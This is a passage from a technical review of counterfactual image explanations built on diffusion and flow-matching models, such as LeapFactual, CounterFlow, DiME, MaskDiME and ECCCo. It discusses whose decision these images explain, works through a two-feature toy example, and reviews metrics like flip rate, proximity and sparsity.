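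TIME failed on driving scenes, where the classifier labeled photographs taken from a car as "stop" or "forward". It flipped 81.8% of the labels but changed most of each image. Its results scored 0.765 on a similarity measure for general images, against more than 0.99 for ACE. Some results were still informative. In one scene, the red lights disappeared, motion blur appeared, and the label changed from "stop" to "forward". But when the whole street also changes, a viewer can't tell which differences changed the label.

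Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the failure to the many factors that affect such a decision. The class token may also contribute, since it represents everything typical of the scenes for which the classifier predicts "stop". Streets with stopped traffic have much more in common than portraits of smiling people, which share little besides the smile and its correlates.

### Training a diffusion model for the round trip

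Huang and colleagues change the diffusion model itself instead of the inversion. They work with three-dimensional brain scans labelled by age and sex, and they adapt cycle consistency, the penalty that earlier work had applied to adversarial networks. If $\hat x_0(x_t, t, y)$ is the network's one-step estimate of the clean scan, the penalty is

$$\bigl\lVert x_0 - \hat x_0\bigl(\hat x_0(x_t,t,y'),\,t,\,y\bigr) \bigr\rVert$$

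To compute the penalty, they denoise the scan under a different age or sex, add noise again, denoise under the original label, and compare the result with the original scan. They first trained an ordinary diffusion model for 400,000 steps, then trained it with this penalty for only 2,000 more.

They then changed the ages in 50 validation scans by 10, 30 or 60 years and used a separate network to estimate the ages of the results. That network's average error on real scans is 2.2 years. For the counterfactuals, the average error was 9.7 years before the cycle training and 7.9 after it. Changes of 60 years improved most, with the error falling from 15.1 to 10.0 years in one direction and from 12.8 to 7.7 in the other. Realism stayed about the same.

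These results are somewhat surprising, because a model that ignores the label would satisfy the cycle penalty perfectly. Another term in the training loss also encourages the network to ignore age, since it trains the network to predict the noise in the original scan when given the wrong age. This phase may have been too short for the model to learn to ignore age. Huang and colleagues also say that cycle training preserves a person's anatomy, but their scores measure age, sex, realism and diversity, and none compares a counterfactual with the scan it came from.

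### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to move noise to images along a continuous path. One draws a noise sample $z_0$ and a training image $z_1$, picks a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and takes the corresponding point on the straight line between them. The network $v_\theta$ learns the direction of that line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1, \qquad \text{minimise } \bigl\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, y) - (z_1 - z_0)\bigr\rVert^2$$

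Lines from different pairs cross, and at a crossing the network can only learn their average direction. The paths it produces therefore bend instead of crossing, and each starting point leads to a single image. To generate an image, one starts from noise and follows $v_\theta$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in small steps. Following it from $t=1$ to $t=0$ turns an image back into noise.

As with DDIM, the label swap runs the model backwards under the source label, then forwards under the target label. The numerical steps again introduce some error. Training takes relatively little compute because it doesn't require computing a whole path.

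### LeapFactual

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this swap to the latent codes of an existing autoencoder or adversarial network. It groups the codes by the classifier's prediction and trains a flow from Gaussian noise to the codes of each class. A "leap" follows the flow backwards under the current prediction, then forwards under the target class.

A complete leap replaces all the class information. For a smaller change, Cao and colleagues shorten both halves of the leap, for example to a tenth of their length. In their toy problem, each point is the sum of a class centre and an individual offset, and a short leap moves the centre part of the way to the target while the offset stays the same. After each short leap, they decode and classify the result, and they repeat the process until the classifier predicts the target class. The method therefore stops near the classifier's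 boundary, as a search for the nearest counterfactual does. An optional second stage makes the forward half slightly longer than the backward half, which pushes the code further into the target class. Cao and colleagues call the results reliable counterfactuals.

They also give a theorem that, at the optimum, the information lost between the original code $z_1$ and its noise code $z_0$ is exactly the predicted class $C$. The proof assumes that $z_1$ contains $C$ completely and that, in the ideal case, $z_0$ depends only on features unrelated to the class, so the mutual information $I(z_0; C)$ is 0.

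The theorem thus assumes much of what one would like to prove. The assumption is reasonable for a perfectly trained flow, because training connects every class to the same Gaussian distribution, which is stricter than matching only the pooled codes. But the theorem doesn't establish how close a real network is to this ideal. Nor does it determine which member of the target class each original should become. A flow that turned thick, upright 4s into slanted 9s could lose exactly the same information as one that preserved their style.

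The first experiment used Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with measured stroke properties, and a classifier with 96.6% accuracy. One baseline searched the autoencoder's codes using the classifier's gradients, and another did an ordinary label swap with a conditional autoencoder. The last two columns give the average relative change in a property from the reconstructed original.

| Method | Classifier returns the target | Change in thickness | Change in stroke length |
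|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 82.8% | 17.2% | 24.7% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 94.2% | 8.6% | 30.0% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 8.1% | 21.3% |
| LeapFactual with second stage | 99.1% | 9.0% | 27.3% |

Cao and colleagues treat smaller changes as better, which makes sense for thickness. But an 8 should have a longer stroke than a 1, so a small change in length can also mean that the digit hasn't fully become an 8. The conditional autoencoder received dataset labels, while LeapFactual received the classifier's predictions, so the two methods differ in their labels as well as in their kind of generative model.

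The second experiment examined counterfactuals near the boundary. Cao and colleagues trained a weak classifier on a fifth of a set of galaxy images and a stronger one on all of them, with test accuracies of about 81% and 85%. The weak classifier assigned 98.2% of its counterfactuals to the target class, but the strong classifier assigned only 47.4% of them to that class. After 25 steps of the second stage, the figures were 96.1% for the weak classifier and 81.7% for the strong one. The images also became less similar to the originals, with structural similarity falling from 0.858 to 0.742.

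They then added the counterfactuals to the weak classifier's training data, labelled with their target classes. The ordinary ones lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, and the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. This is good evidence that many of the ordinary counterfactuals didn't show the target class. The ordinary ones may still explain the weak classifier more accurately, since they show where its decision changes. The agreement of 81.7% is probably somewhat too high, because Cao and colleagues used the strong classifier's predictions to choose the settings of the second stage.

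In the third experiment, CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, took the place of a human judge and labeled faces as smiling or not. Five leaps changed the label for 70.6% of 1,024 faces, and twenty leaps changed it for 99.3%. The method needs only the judge's labels, so a person could in principle supply them, but no people took part. All the faces came from a generator, which avoided the difficult step of finding codes for real photographs.

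LeapFactual trains quickly when the codes are short, and training the flow on the digits took only 80 seconds. But the galaxy experiment used 250 leaps per image, decoding the result and querying the classifier after each one. The autoencoder also limits how much detail the images can retain.

### From one class straight to another

Flow matching can connect any two distributions, so in CounterFlow, Sevellec and colleagues leave out the noise and put images of the source class at $t=0$ and images of the target class at $t=1$. Their network receives both labels and works directly on the pixels. To make a counterfactual, the method starts at the original image and follows the learned flow once, in 40 steps.

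The method has no latent code to keep the other features in place, so Sevellec and colleagues use the training pairs instead. They pair each source image with the target image whose autoencoder code is closest, chosen from a batch of 256 images of each class, so a brown horse facing left is likely to be paired with a similar deer. They also add a loss term that rewards steps that make the classifier return the target class.

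On CIFAR-10, all of CounterFlow's counterfactuals changed the prediction to the target class. The rate was 99.0% for C3LT, which trains separate adversarial networks for each pair of classes, and 16% for FastDiME, a diffusion method that uses the classifier's gradients. The Fréchet Inception Distance to real images of the target class was 62.5 for CounterFlow and 115.0 for C3LT. CounterFlow needed less than half as much computation per image as C3LT, and FastDiME needed about 900 times as much as CounterFlow. On MNIST, CounterFlow changed 99.6% of the predictions and its counterfactuals came closest to the target class, while LeapFactual's stayed closer to the source.

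Variations of the CIFAR-10 model show what each part contributes:

| Version | Predictions changed to the target | Distance to target class |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100.0% | 62.5 |
| Random training pairs | 99.9% | 63.3 |
| No classifier term | 68.9% | 67.6 |
| Classifier term only | 48.9% | 444.9 |
| Full method, robust classifier | 83.5% | 55.7 |

Without the classifier term, about a third of the images fail to change the prediction, although the network has learned to move from one class to the other. The term may work partly by adding small patterns to which the classifier is sensitive. The last row supports this explanation, since CounterFlow changed the robust classifier's prediction less often but with more realistic images. A robust classifier is trained to resist adversarial examples, so it responds less to such patterns. Sevellec and colleagues give much the same explanation.

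CounterFlow gains speed but loses the guarantee of both conditions that define a label swap. Asking for the original label may not return the original image, and the results may not cover the whole target class, because nearest-neighbour pairing can use some target images many times and others never. Random pairing avoids the second problem but gave a slightly worse distance to the source class (125.1 against 117.0).

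That distance is also the study's only numerical test of whether the image stayed close to the original, although it compares whole collections rather than individual pairs. The example pictures show colours, poses and backgrounds carried over from the originals, but they are only 32 pixels wide. Sevellec and colleagues haven't tried larger images, and the network would have to learn 999,000 ordered pairs of classes for ImageNet.

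### Swapping without inversion

Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, keep an ordinary label-conditional flow but never compute a latent code. They use FlowEdit, an image-editing formula by Kulikov and colleagues, which starts at the original image $x$ and adds up the differences between what the network does under the two labels:

$$s_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon, \qquad \frac{dz_t}{dt} = \mathbb E_\epsilon\bigl[\,v_\theta(z_t + s_t - x,\; t,\; y') - v_\theta(s_t,\; t,\; y)\,\bigr]$$

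Here $s_t$ is the original image with random noise added, and $z_t$ is the edited image so far, starting from $z_0 = x$. Each step adds the same random noise to both images and computes the network's direction under the source label and under the target label. The edited image then moves by the difference between the two directions, averaged over several noise draws.

If the two labels are the same, the difference is zero, so the method returns the original latent exactly, however many steps it takes. As with Pawlowski and colleagues' correction for blur, passing this test is therefore no evidence of a good network.

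The formula no longer guarantees that the results follow the target class's distribution. In the worked example, even with a perfect network and unlimited steps and noise draws, it turns the input 3 into about 11.52 instead of 12. Swapping all of class A gives the right mean of 10, but a standard deviation of $\tfrac{2}{\sqrt 3}\ln(2+\sqrt 3) \approx 1.52$ instead of 2, so the swapped images are too similar to one another.

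Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared this inversion-free method with inversion on the same trained networks. With Stable Diffusion 3 and CelebA faces, both changed a person's apparent age about equally well, with classifier scores of 0.87 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The inversion-free images stayed much closer to the originals, with a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.078 against 0.369. But for baldness, the inversion-free method almost always failed, scoring 0.04 against 0.41 for inversion. On a smaller network trained only on CelebA, and with equal computation, the inversion-free method scored higher on all four attributes they tested, so which method does better depends partly on the network. The smaller network also tended to produce similar faces whatever the original was, a problem that showed up in neither the classifier score nor the perceptual distance.

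In brain scans, they asked for ventricles as large as the 95th percentile of the dataset and measured the results.

| | Inversion | Inversion-free |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested enlargement achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| Distance from the original before any edit | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Distance after enlarging and then restoring | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable results | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

Inversion achieved far more of the requested change, but it also altered the scan when no change was requested. When each method enlarged the ventricles and then restored their original size, inversion's result was about nine times as far from the original scan as the inversion-free method's. Vishnubhatla and colleagues recommend inversion when the size of the change matters most, and the inversion-free method when the rest of the anatomy must stay the same. A doctor comparing two scans usually needs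 both the right amount of change and unchanged anatomy elsewhere. Enlarging the ventricles by less than half the requested amount could make a disease look milder than it is, while a large change elsewhere in the brain could look like a symptom.

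## Whose decision the image explains

Suppose a laboratory trains a conditional generative model on scans that doctors have labelled healthy or diseased, and two hospitals use it to explain two different classifiers. Both hospitals get the same counterfactual image for the same scan, because the generative model has no information about either classifier. The image would stay the same even if one hospital replaced its classifier's weights with random numbers. (Researchers apply this test to saliency maps, which should change when the weights do.) The image shows how diseased scans in the dataset differ from healthy ones, as far as the generative model has learned the difference.

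Running a classifier on the image shows only whether the prediction changes. If the classifier is accurate and the generator is good, the prediction will almost always change, as in the earlier example with normal distributions.

### Images that explain the data

Sometimes the goal is to understand the data. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactual images to teach people distinctions that even experts struggle to put into words. One dataset contains simulated images of gas falling into black holes under two physical regimes, called MAD and SANE. Another contains photographs of monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look very similar.

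DIFFusion uses a diffusion model whose input is not a label but an embedding, a list of numbers that CLIP computes from an image. To change the class of an image $x$, it proceeds as follows:

1. Invert the image and store the noise for every denoising step.
2. Average the embeddings of the training images in each class, using the dataset labels, and subtract the source average from the target average.
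3. Add this difference to the embedding $E(x)$ of the original image, scaled by a strength $\omega$:

$$\hat c = E(x) + \omega\,\bigl(\bar E_{\text{target}} - \bar E_{\text{source}}\bigr)$$

4. Denoise with the stored noise and the new embedding $\hat c$, skipping some of the early steps to keep more of the original.

Chiquier and colleagues use a classifier only at the end. They generate ten versions of the image, each edited more strongly than the last, and keep the first one that a group of three networks assigns to the target class. The direction of the edit therefore comes from the dataset labels, and the networks' predictions only set its strength. The method changed the networks' prediction for 98% to 100% of the images in each of six datasets.

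To test whether people learn from these images, the researchers divided student volunteers into three groups of ten. Everyone studied for three minutes and then sorted 50 images, 25 from each class. The first group studied only ordinary labelled images. The other two spent one minute on those and two minutes on videos in which a real image turned into its counterfactual, made either by DIFFusion or by the best of the other methods.

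| Study material | Black holes: average score | Butterflies: average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Labelled images and the other method's videos | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Labelled images and DIFFusion's videos | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The gains over labelled images alone were statistically significant in both datasets, but their exact size is uncertain because each group had only ten people. The volunteers in the middle row also watched one class turn into the other, but learned no more than the first group. So the format alone doesn't explain the improvement, and DIFFusion's images must have shown the differences more clearly. In the black hole images, for example, they drew attention to the brightness of a ring and the evenness of the wisps around it, features that Chiquier and colleagues say experts had not identified before.

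Dataset labels work well here because the volunteers wanted to recognise butterflies and there was no classifier's decision to explain. But the images show every difference between the two sets of photographs, including accidental ones. When the researchers turned squirreltail, a grass of dry places, into Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones, the background changed more than the plant. A learner could mistake the background for a feature of the species and still do well on a test using photographs from the same collection.

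### An example with two features

A classifier trained on those photographs might use the plant, the background or both. We can't tell which from the counterfactual image. For example, suppose each photograph consists of two numbers, one for the shape of the plant and one for the dampness of the background. Both numbers average 0 in class A and 4 in class B. Within each class they are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. A label swap from A to B then adds 4 to each number, so it turns (0.5, −0.5) into (4.5, 3.5).

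A classifier that returns B whenever the first number exceeds 2 is correct about 97.7% of the time, and its prediction for this photograph changes from A to B. Someone comparing the two photographs sees a different plant in a damper place and might reasonably conclude that both changes affected the prediction, but the classifier never uses the background.

Reverting one feature at a time exposes this. If we restore the original background, we get (4.5, −0.5), which the classifier still assigns to B. If we restore the original plant instead, we get (0.5, 3.5), and the prediction returns to A. The same two checks can distinguish classifiers that all respond identically to the full label swap:

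| The classifier returns B when | Original (0.5, −0.5) | Label swap (4.5, 3.5) | Background restored (4.5, −0.5) | Plant restored (0.5, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first number exceeds 2 | A | B | B | A |
| The second number exceeds 2 | A | B | A | B |
| Both exceed 2 | A | B | A | A |
| At least one exceeds 2 | A | B | B | B |

In the last row, restoring either feature alone makes no difference because changing either one is enough to change the prediction. This result could be misread as showing that neither feature matters. The mistake is easy to notice with two features, because restoring both gives back the original and its prediction. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, and testing only one feature at a time can miss groups of features that substitute for each other.

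The partly restored photographs are also very unusual. In (4.5, −0.5), the first number is 4.5 standard deviations above the average for A, and the second is 4.5 below the average for B. A simple threshold still gives a sensible answer there, but if a neural network wasn't trained on such combinations, its output may be a poor guide to its decisions on ordinary photographs.

Real images also don't come with a list of their features. One can copy a region of the original back into the counterfactual, but the seam may affect the classifier. Many features also extend beyond one region. A smile changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, and colour balance affects every pixel. A generator with a separate input for each feature avoids the seams, but one can then test only the features that somebody thought to separate. Sauer and Geiger's model, for example, separates shape, texture and background.

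### Giving the generator the classifier's output

The most direct way to connect the image to a classifier is to replace the dataset label with the classifier's output. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2019), by Singla and colleagues, does this with an adversarial network. The user chooses how confident the classifier should be, and the network generates an image to match (Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues, *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, 2024). Asking for 10%, 30%, 50% and so on produces a series of images with gradually more evidence for the target class. Other methods use the predicted class instead of a confidence. For example, Jeanneret and colleagues do this with the text tokens they learn for TIME.

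These methods need the classifier's outputs on a large set of images and a generator trained for that classifier. They can also be wrong, as the two-feature example shows. Suppose we group the photographs by the predictions of the classifier that uses only the plant, and train a generator on these groups. About 97.7% of the photographs the classifier assigns to B are Bs, so the second number averages $0.977 \times 4 \approx 3.91$ in that group. It averages about 0.09 in the group predicted as A. Swapping the label therefore still changes the background by about 3.8 on average, almost as much as before, although this classifier ignores the background.

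Checking the classifier's output during training doesn't stop the generator from changing the background. The output depends only on the plant, so the check doesn't penalize background changes, and the requirement that images look realistic favours them. Using the classifier's labels helps where they disagree with the dataset's. If the classifier were wrong more often, the two groups of images would differ less in their backgrounds. But an accurate classifier sorts the images into almost the same groups as the dataset labels do.

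*Explaining in Style* (Lang and colleagues, 2021) introduces StylEx, which trains an image generator using the classifier's outputs, then searches the generator's internal coordinates for those that affect the classifier most. It shows the effect of one coordinate at a time, such as a wider smile or thicker glasses. This is similar to the reverting test, except that it adds one change to the original instead of removing one from the counterfactual. If one coordinate controlled the plant and another the background, StylEx would correctly show that only the first mattered.

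A single coordinate may control both features, in which case changing it alters the prediction and the viewer again sees both changes. Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone can't ensure that each coordinate describes one factor. The search is also slow. According to Haselhoff and colleagues, StylEx has to run an optimisation and query the classifier repeatedly for every image it explains.

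### Steering diffusion with the classifier's gradient

A classifier's gradient measures how its output responds to a small change in each pixel. In the example, the score is the first number minus 2, so its gradient is $(1, 0)$. Following this gradient changes the plant and leaves the background alone. On real images, following the gradient also tends to produce adversarial examples, so several methods combine it with a diffusion model that keeps the image realistic.

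DiME (2022) was the first to do so. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, describe its procedure and build on it:

1. Add noise to the original image, up to step 60 of 200 in their experiments.
2. Estimate what the noisy image would look like without noise.
3. Run the classifier on this estimate $x_t$ and compute the gradient of the loss

$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}}(x_t, y') + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}(x_t, x) + \lambda_l \lVert x_t - x \rVert_1$$

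4. Remove a little noise, adjusting the result in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 2.

The first term in the loss favours the target class $y'$, and the other two keep the image close to the original, as measured by a perceptual network and by pixel differences. The second step is necessary because the classifier was trained on clean images and gives unreliable gradients on noisy ones. DiME repeats the denoising process each time to get a clean estimate, which takes around 1,800 steps per counterfactual according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026). FastDiME estimates the clean image in one step, but less accurately.

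DVCE (2022) deals with the adversarial patterns by using a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples. It adjusts that classifier's gradient to lie within a limited angle of the first classifier's gradient, so the adjusted direction still raises the first classifier's score for the target class. ACE (2023) starts with an adversarial attack, uses a diffusion model to turn the result into a more meaningful change, and then restricts the edit to the regions that changed most. DVCE produces better images, but its explanation depends partly on the second classifier. The image may therefore show a change in a feature that the second classifier responds to but the first ignores.

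At every step, MaskDiME allows changes only where the gradient is largest, for example in the top 5% of pixels when changing a smile. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses such a mask, but keeps the image at one noise level instead of gradually denoising it. It makes up to 15 corrections and stops as soon as the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 85%. The results below are for smiles in CelebA, with realism measured by FID (lower is better).

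| Method | Where the edit can appear | Predictions flipped | FID | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Anywhere | 97.2% | 3.17 | 0.73 |
| FastDiME | Where pixels have changed most | 99.0% | 4.18 | 0.76 |
| ACE | Where a first attempt changed most | 97.6% | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| MaskDiME | Where the gradient is largest | 100.0% | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| FiRe | The largest connected region of large gradients | 100.0% | 0.69 | 0.93 |

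The masks matter for realism. When Guo and colleagues removed theirs but kept the same strong guidance, the method still flipped every prediction, but the FID worsened from 0.71 to 15.94. Part of that gap arises because copying most of an image from the original improves its FID, a bias Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

For explaining a classifier, it matters more whether the edit shows what the decision depends on. Here the gradient has an advantage over a generator that receives only predictions, because the gradient can separate two features that always occur together in the data. The diffusion model can undo this advantage. In the example, almost every photograph with a first number of 4.5 has a second number near 4, so a model that keeps images realistic will add the damp background even though the gradient didn't require it. The distance penalties and masks counteract this only if the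 penalties are strong enough and the background lies outside the mask.

A mask can make an explanation look more trustworthy than it is. Guo and colleagues report that MaskDiME's edits match the classifier's saliency map better than those of earlier methods. But the method uses gradients to decide where an edit may appear, so some agreement with a gradient-based map is unavoidable and isn't independent evidence that either the edits or the map is right. Guo and colleagues also warn that gradients become noisy when there are many classes, which can put the mask in the wrong place, and that no dataset records the correct counterfactual explanations.

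All these methods need access to the classifier's weights, as well as a diffusion model or similar generator for the relevant type of image. FiRe is fast once trained, but each dataset requires a new generator, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours to train on four GPUs. Zeng and colleagues also used FiRe to remove pacemakers from chest X-rays. A pacemaker is a potential shortcut because people who have one usually have a heart condition. FiRe reached the target prediction for every image, with smaller changes to the pixels than the other methods. Finding out whether a heart disease classifier relies on the pacemaker would still require running that classifier on the X-rays with and without the device.

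Gradients also make it possible to compare classifiers directly. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, 2024) optimises the inputs of a diffusion model to produce realistic images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. If one classifier uses only the plant and the other only the background, such an image would show the plant of one class against the background of the other. This is close to (4.5, −0.5), the partly restored photograph that distinguished these two classifiers earlier. The image depends on both classifiers by construction, unlike the result of an ordinary label swap, which is the same for every classifier.

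### Making the classifier and the generator one model

Another option is to build a classifier that generates its own counterfactuals. The GdVAE of Haselhoff and colleagues is a conditional variational autoencoder in which each class has its own Gaussian distribution of latent codes. To classify an image, the model encodes it and uses Bayes' theorem to find which class makes the code most probable. The centre of each Gaussian is a prototype, and decoding it shows the user what the model treats as typical of that class.

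With two classes, the classifier's score is a linear function of the code, $f(z) = w^\top z + b$. The nearest code with any desired score $\delta$ then has a simple formula, if we measure distance in the ordinary way:

$$z' = z + \frac{\delta - f(z)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Decoding $z'$ gives the counterfactual image. If the two numbers in our example were the code, Bayes' theorem would give the score $f(z) = 4z_1 + 4z_2 - 16$. For the input (0.5, −0.5), the score is −16, and the nearest code on the boundary is (2.5, 1.5). The plant and the background both change, and this time the explanation is correct because this classifier uses both.

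The model can explain only its own decisions. A hospital that already has a classifier would have to replace it to use this method, and the new one might make different decisions. The explanation is also exact only for the code, because neural networks still turn the image into a code and the new code back into an image. If the decoder adds a detail that the encoder ignores, the viewer will see a change that had no effect on the score. Encoding the new image again may also give a different score from the one the user requested, so Haselhoff and colleagues add a training penalty to keep the two consistent.

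C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, puts a classifier inside a diffusion model. Partway through each denoising step, the network predicts a set of named attributes, or concepts, such as "smiling" and "young". The user can overwrite one of these predictions, and the rest of the network uses the new value. This makes the requested change explicit, and the method needs no separate classifier for noisy images.

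It is less clear whose decision the result explains. The built-in classifier learned its concepts from dataset labels, and Oueslati and colleagues use an external classifier to measure whether the edit succeeded. For the external classifier, the concept edit is much like a DIFFusion edit, because its direction comes from the data. In edits to smiles, C-VCE flipped 97.9% of the external classifier's predictions, while L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on latent codes, flipped 99.8%. C-VCE changed the pixels less and damaged fewer faces so badly that a face detector failed.

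The two methods differed far more when the researchers tried to add beards to women, who almost never have them in CelebA. L-DVCE changed the prediction to "beard" in 74.8% of cases, often with visible artefacts. C-VCE did so in only 1.3%, and mostly left the face as it was. Oueslati and colleagues treat this as a strength, because C-VCE follows the correlations in its training data. But it is a weakness for someone examining the classifier, because the classifier's response to a woman with a beard could reveal whether it relies on the rest of the face to detect beards, and C-VCE rarely produces such an image.

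### A nine turned into a seven

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, argue that a generative model can make an explanation look convincing while hiding how the classifier behaves. They trained a small network on MNIST, with an accuracy above 90%, and chose a 9 that it classified correctly. They then used three methods to turn it into a 7:

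- The method of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change, gave an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9.
- A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for images that the classifier is certain about, gave something like an adversarial example.
- REVISE, which searches the latent codes of a variational autoencoder, gave a much more believable 7.

The network assigned a very high probability to 7 for all three images, so validity can't be used to choose which one best explains its decision. Most people would choose the third, but that image's appearance depends on the autoencoder, which learned what a 7 looks like from the data. The network may not have learned this. Its high probabilities for the first two images suggest that it can classify an image as a 7 without most of what makes a 7 recognisable to a person.

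Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two requirements. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the target class, $p(x \mid y')$, and faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x \mid y')$, the distribution that the classifier has learned. Most classifiers were not designed to generate images, but we can still derive such a distribution by treating a high score for a class as a high probability. To sample from it, we start with a random image and repeatedly change it to raise the score, adding a little noise each time.

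Their own method, ECCCo, needs no separate generative model. If $s_{y'}(x')$ is the classifier's score for the target class, it minimises

$$L_{\text{class}}(x', y') + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') - \lambda_2\, s_{y'}(x') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

The first two terms are the usual penalties for missing the target prediction and for large changes to the image. The third favours images with a high score for the target class. The last, $\Omega$, penalises images for which other classes remain plausible under the classifier. In the two-feature example, the classifier's score doesn't depend on the background, so ECCCo would alter only the plant. The resulting photograph would be unrealistic, but it would correctly explain the classifier's decision.

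In their results on Californian house prices, which are tabular data rather than images, the realism of ECCCo's counterfactuals depended heavily on the classifier. With an ordinary group of networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were closer than REVISE's to the classifier's own samples (an average distance of 3.69 against 3.96) but much further from real data (1.94 against 0.58). With networks that had also learned to generate data, ECCCo almost matched REVISE on both distances (1.40 against 1.39 and 0.69 against 0.59). A believable counterfactual from ECCCo is therefore some evidence that the classifier has learned realistic classes, whereas REVISE gives believable ones with either kind of network.

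The evidence from images is weaker. For the small MNIST network, the distance to the classifier's own samples was 0.243 for ECCCo and 0.248 for REVISE, a difference of about 2%. For a convolutional network, the two distances were equal to three decimal places. The comparison also favored ECCCo, because Altmeyer and colleagues designed it to produce high-scoring images and measured faithfulness using high-scoring samples.

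A more basic problem with their definition is that it depends on more than the classifier's decisions. A classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores. If "7" and "9" are the only classes and an image scores 3 for "7" and 1 for "9", the probability of "7" is about 88%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged. The amount added can differ from image to image without changing any prediction, as long as it is the same for both classes, but it can completely change which images score highest for "7". Two classifiers that make the same predictions for every image could therefore have different faithful counterfactuals under this definition. A high rating for faithfulness does not establish that the displayed change is what a decision depends on.

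### What physicians found in medical classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual images to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes (*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*). They generated versions of skin photographs that changed each classifier's prediction, and asked dermatologists to describe the medically relevant differences. Some were features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which ought not to affect the diagnosis.

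The physicians were essential here because a generative model doesn't label the features it changes, and someone without medical training might not know which of them belong to the disease. But a dermatologist can only judge whether a visible change makes medical sense, not whether the classifier used it. A generator can change the skin texture simply because that texture tends to accompany melanoma in the data. It is easy to test whether the classifier uses colour balance, because anyone can adjust it in a real photograph and run the classifier again, but skin texture is harder to change on its own.

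Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks, using photographs of the retina and of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. They showed the most influential attributes, one at a time, to a panel that included clinicians and experts from other fields. The panel recognised many known signs of disease, such as types of cataract and an enlarged heart. It also found that underexposed X-rays made a classifier more likely to predict an abnormality, and that eye make-up was associated with a prediction of low haemoglobin.

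The make-up result shows why the panel needed more than medical knowledge. Women have lower haemoglobin on average and are more likely to wear make-up, so make-up is associated with low haemoglobin without causing it. A few attributes had no known explanation, including differences in the retina between men and women. Lang and colleagues present these as hypotheses to research further, and caution that their method was not designed to establish causes.

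## What counts as a good counterfactual image

Few studies can show every image to a panel of physicians, so most report a set of scores instead, one for each property a good counterfactual image should have. A method can score well on any one of these without explaining anything.

### Validity

An image $x'$ is valid if the classifier $f$ assigns it to the target class $y'$. The flip rate is the share of the $N$ attempts that succeed:

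$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\bigl[f(x'_i) = y'_i\bigr]$$

If a counterfactual only has to flip the classifier's prediction, adversarial examples count as successes. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) therefore test each flipped image on a second network, trained from a different random initialization to imitate the classifier. The non-adversarial rate is the share of these images that also flip the second network's prediction. In one test, they added a copyright mark to CelebA faces so that it correlated with smiling. DiME flipped 88.5% of the smile classifier's predictions, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the second network.

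A flip that doesn't carry over to the classifier's imitation can still be informative. The image may lie just past the classifier's boundary, or it may reveal a quirk of the classifier that the imitation lacks.

### Proximity and sparsity

The simplest measure of proximity adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of the two images. Moving a face two pixels to the left changes almost every pixel, though a person would hardly notice. Perceptual distances such as LPIPS instead compare the activations that the two images produce in a pretrained network.

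The two kinds of distance can rank models differently. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues reconstructed CelebA faces with several models. An adversarial network did better than a hierarchical autoencoder on pixel distance (115 against 129) but far worse on LPIPS (0.290 against 0.063). The LPIPS ranking matches how the pictures look, since the autoencoder kept the details of the face while the adversarial network altered facial features and the background.

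For faces, researchers also compare the two images using a face-recognition network. Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between the network's outputs for the two images, and face verification is the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.5. Verification no longer distinguishes the best methods, because they all score close to 100%. The network should ignore background and lighting, so neither score penalises changes to them much.

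Sparsity concerns how many features change. The usual measure for faces uses a separate classifier $O_a$ for each attribute $a$, such as glasses or blond hair, and counts the attributes that differ:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a}\mathbf 1\bigl[O_a(x'_i)\neq O_a(x_i)\bigr]$$

This count misses anything that isn't on the list of attributes. It also penalises changes that belong in the explanation. If a smile classifier responds to make-up, for example, a counterfactual that adds make-up is correct.

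Bender and colleagues instead measure sparsity using the size of each change. They divide the average of the other changes by the largest change and subtract the result from 1. Changes of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give a sparsity of about 0.92. The score would be the same if every change were a tenth as large, or if the largest change were irrelevant to the classifier.

### Realism and pasted pixels

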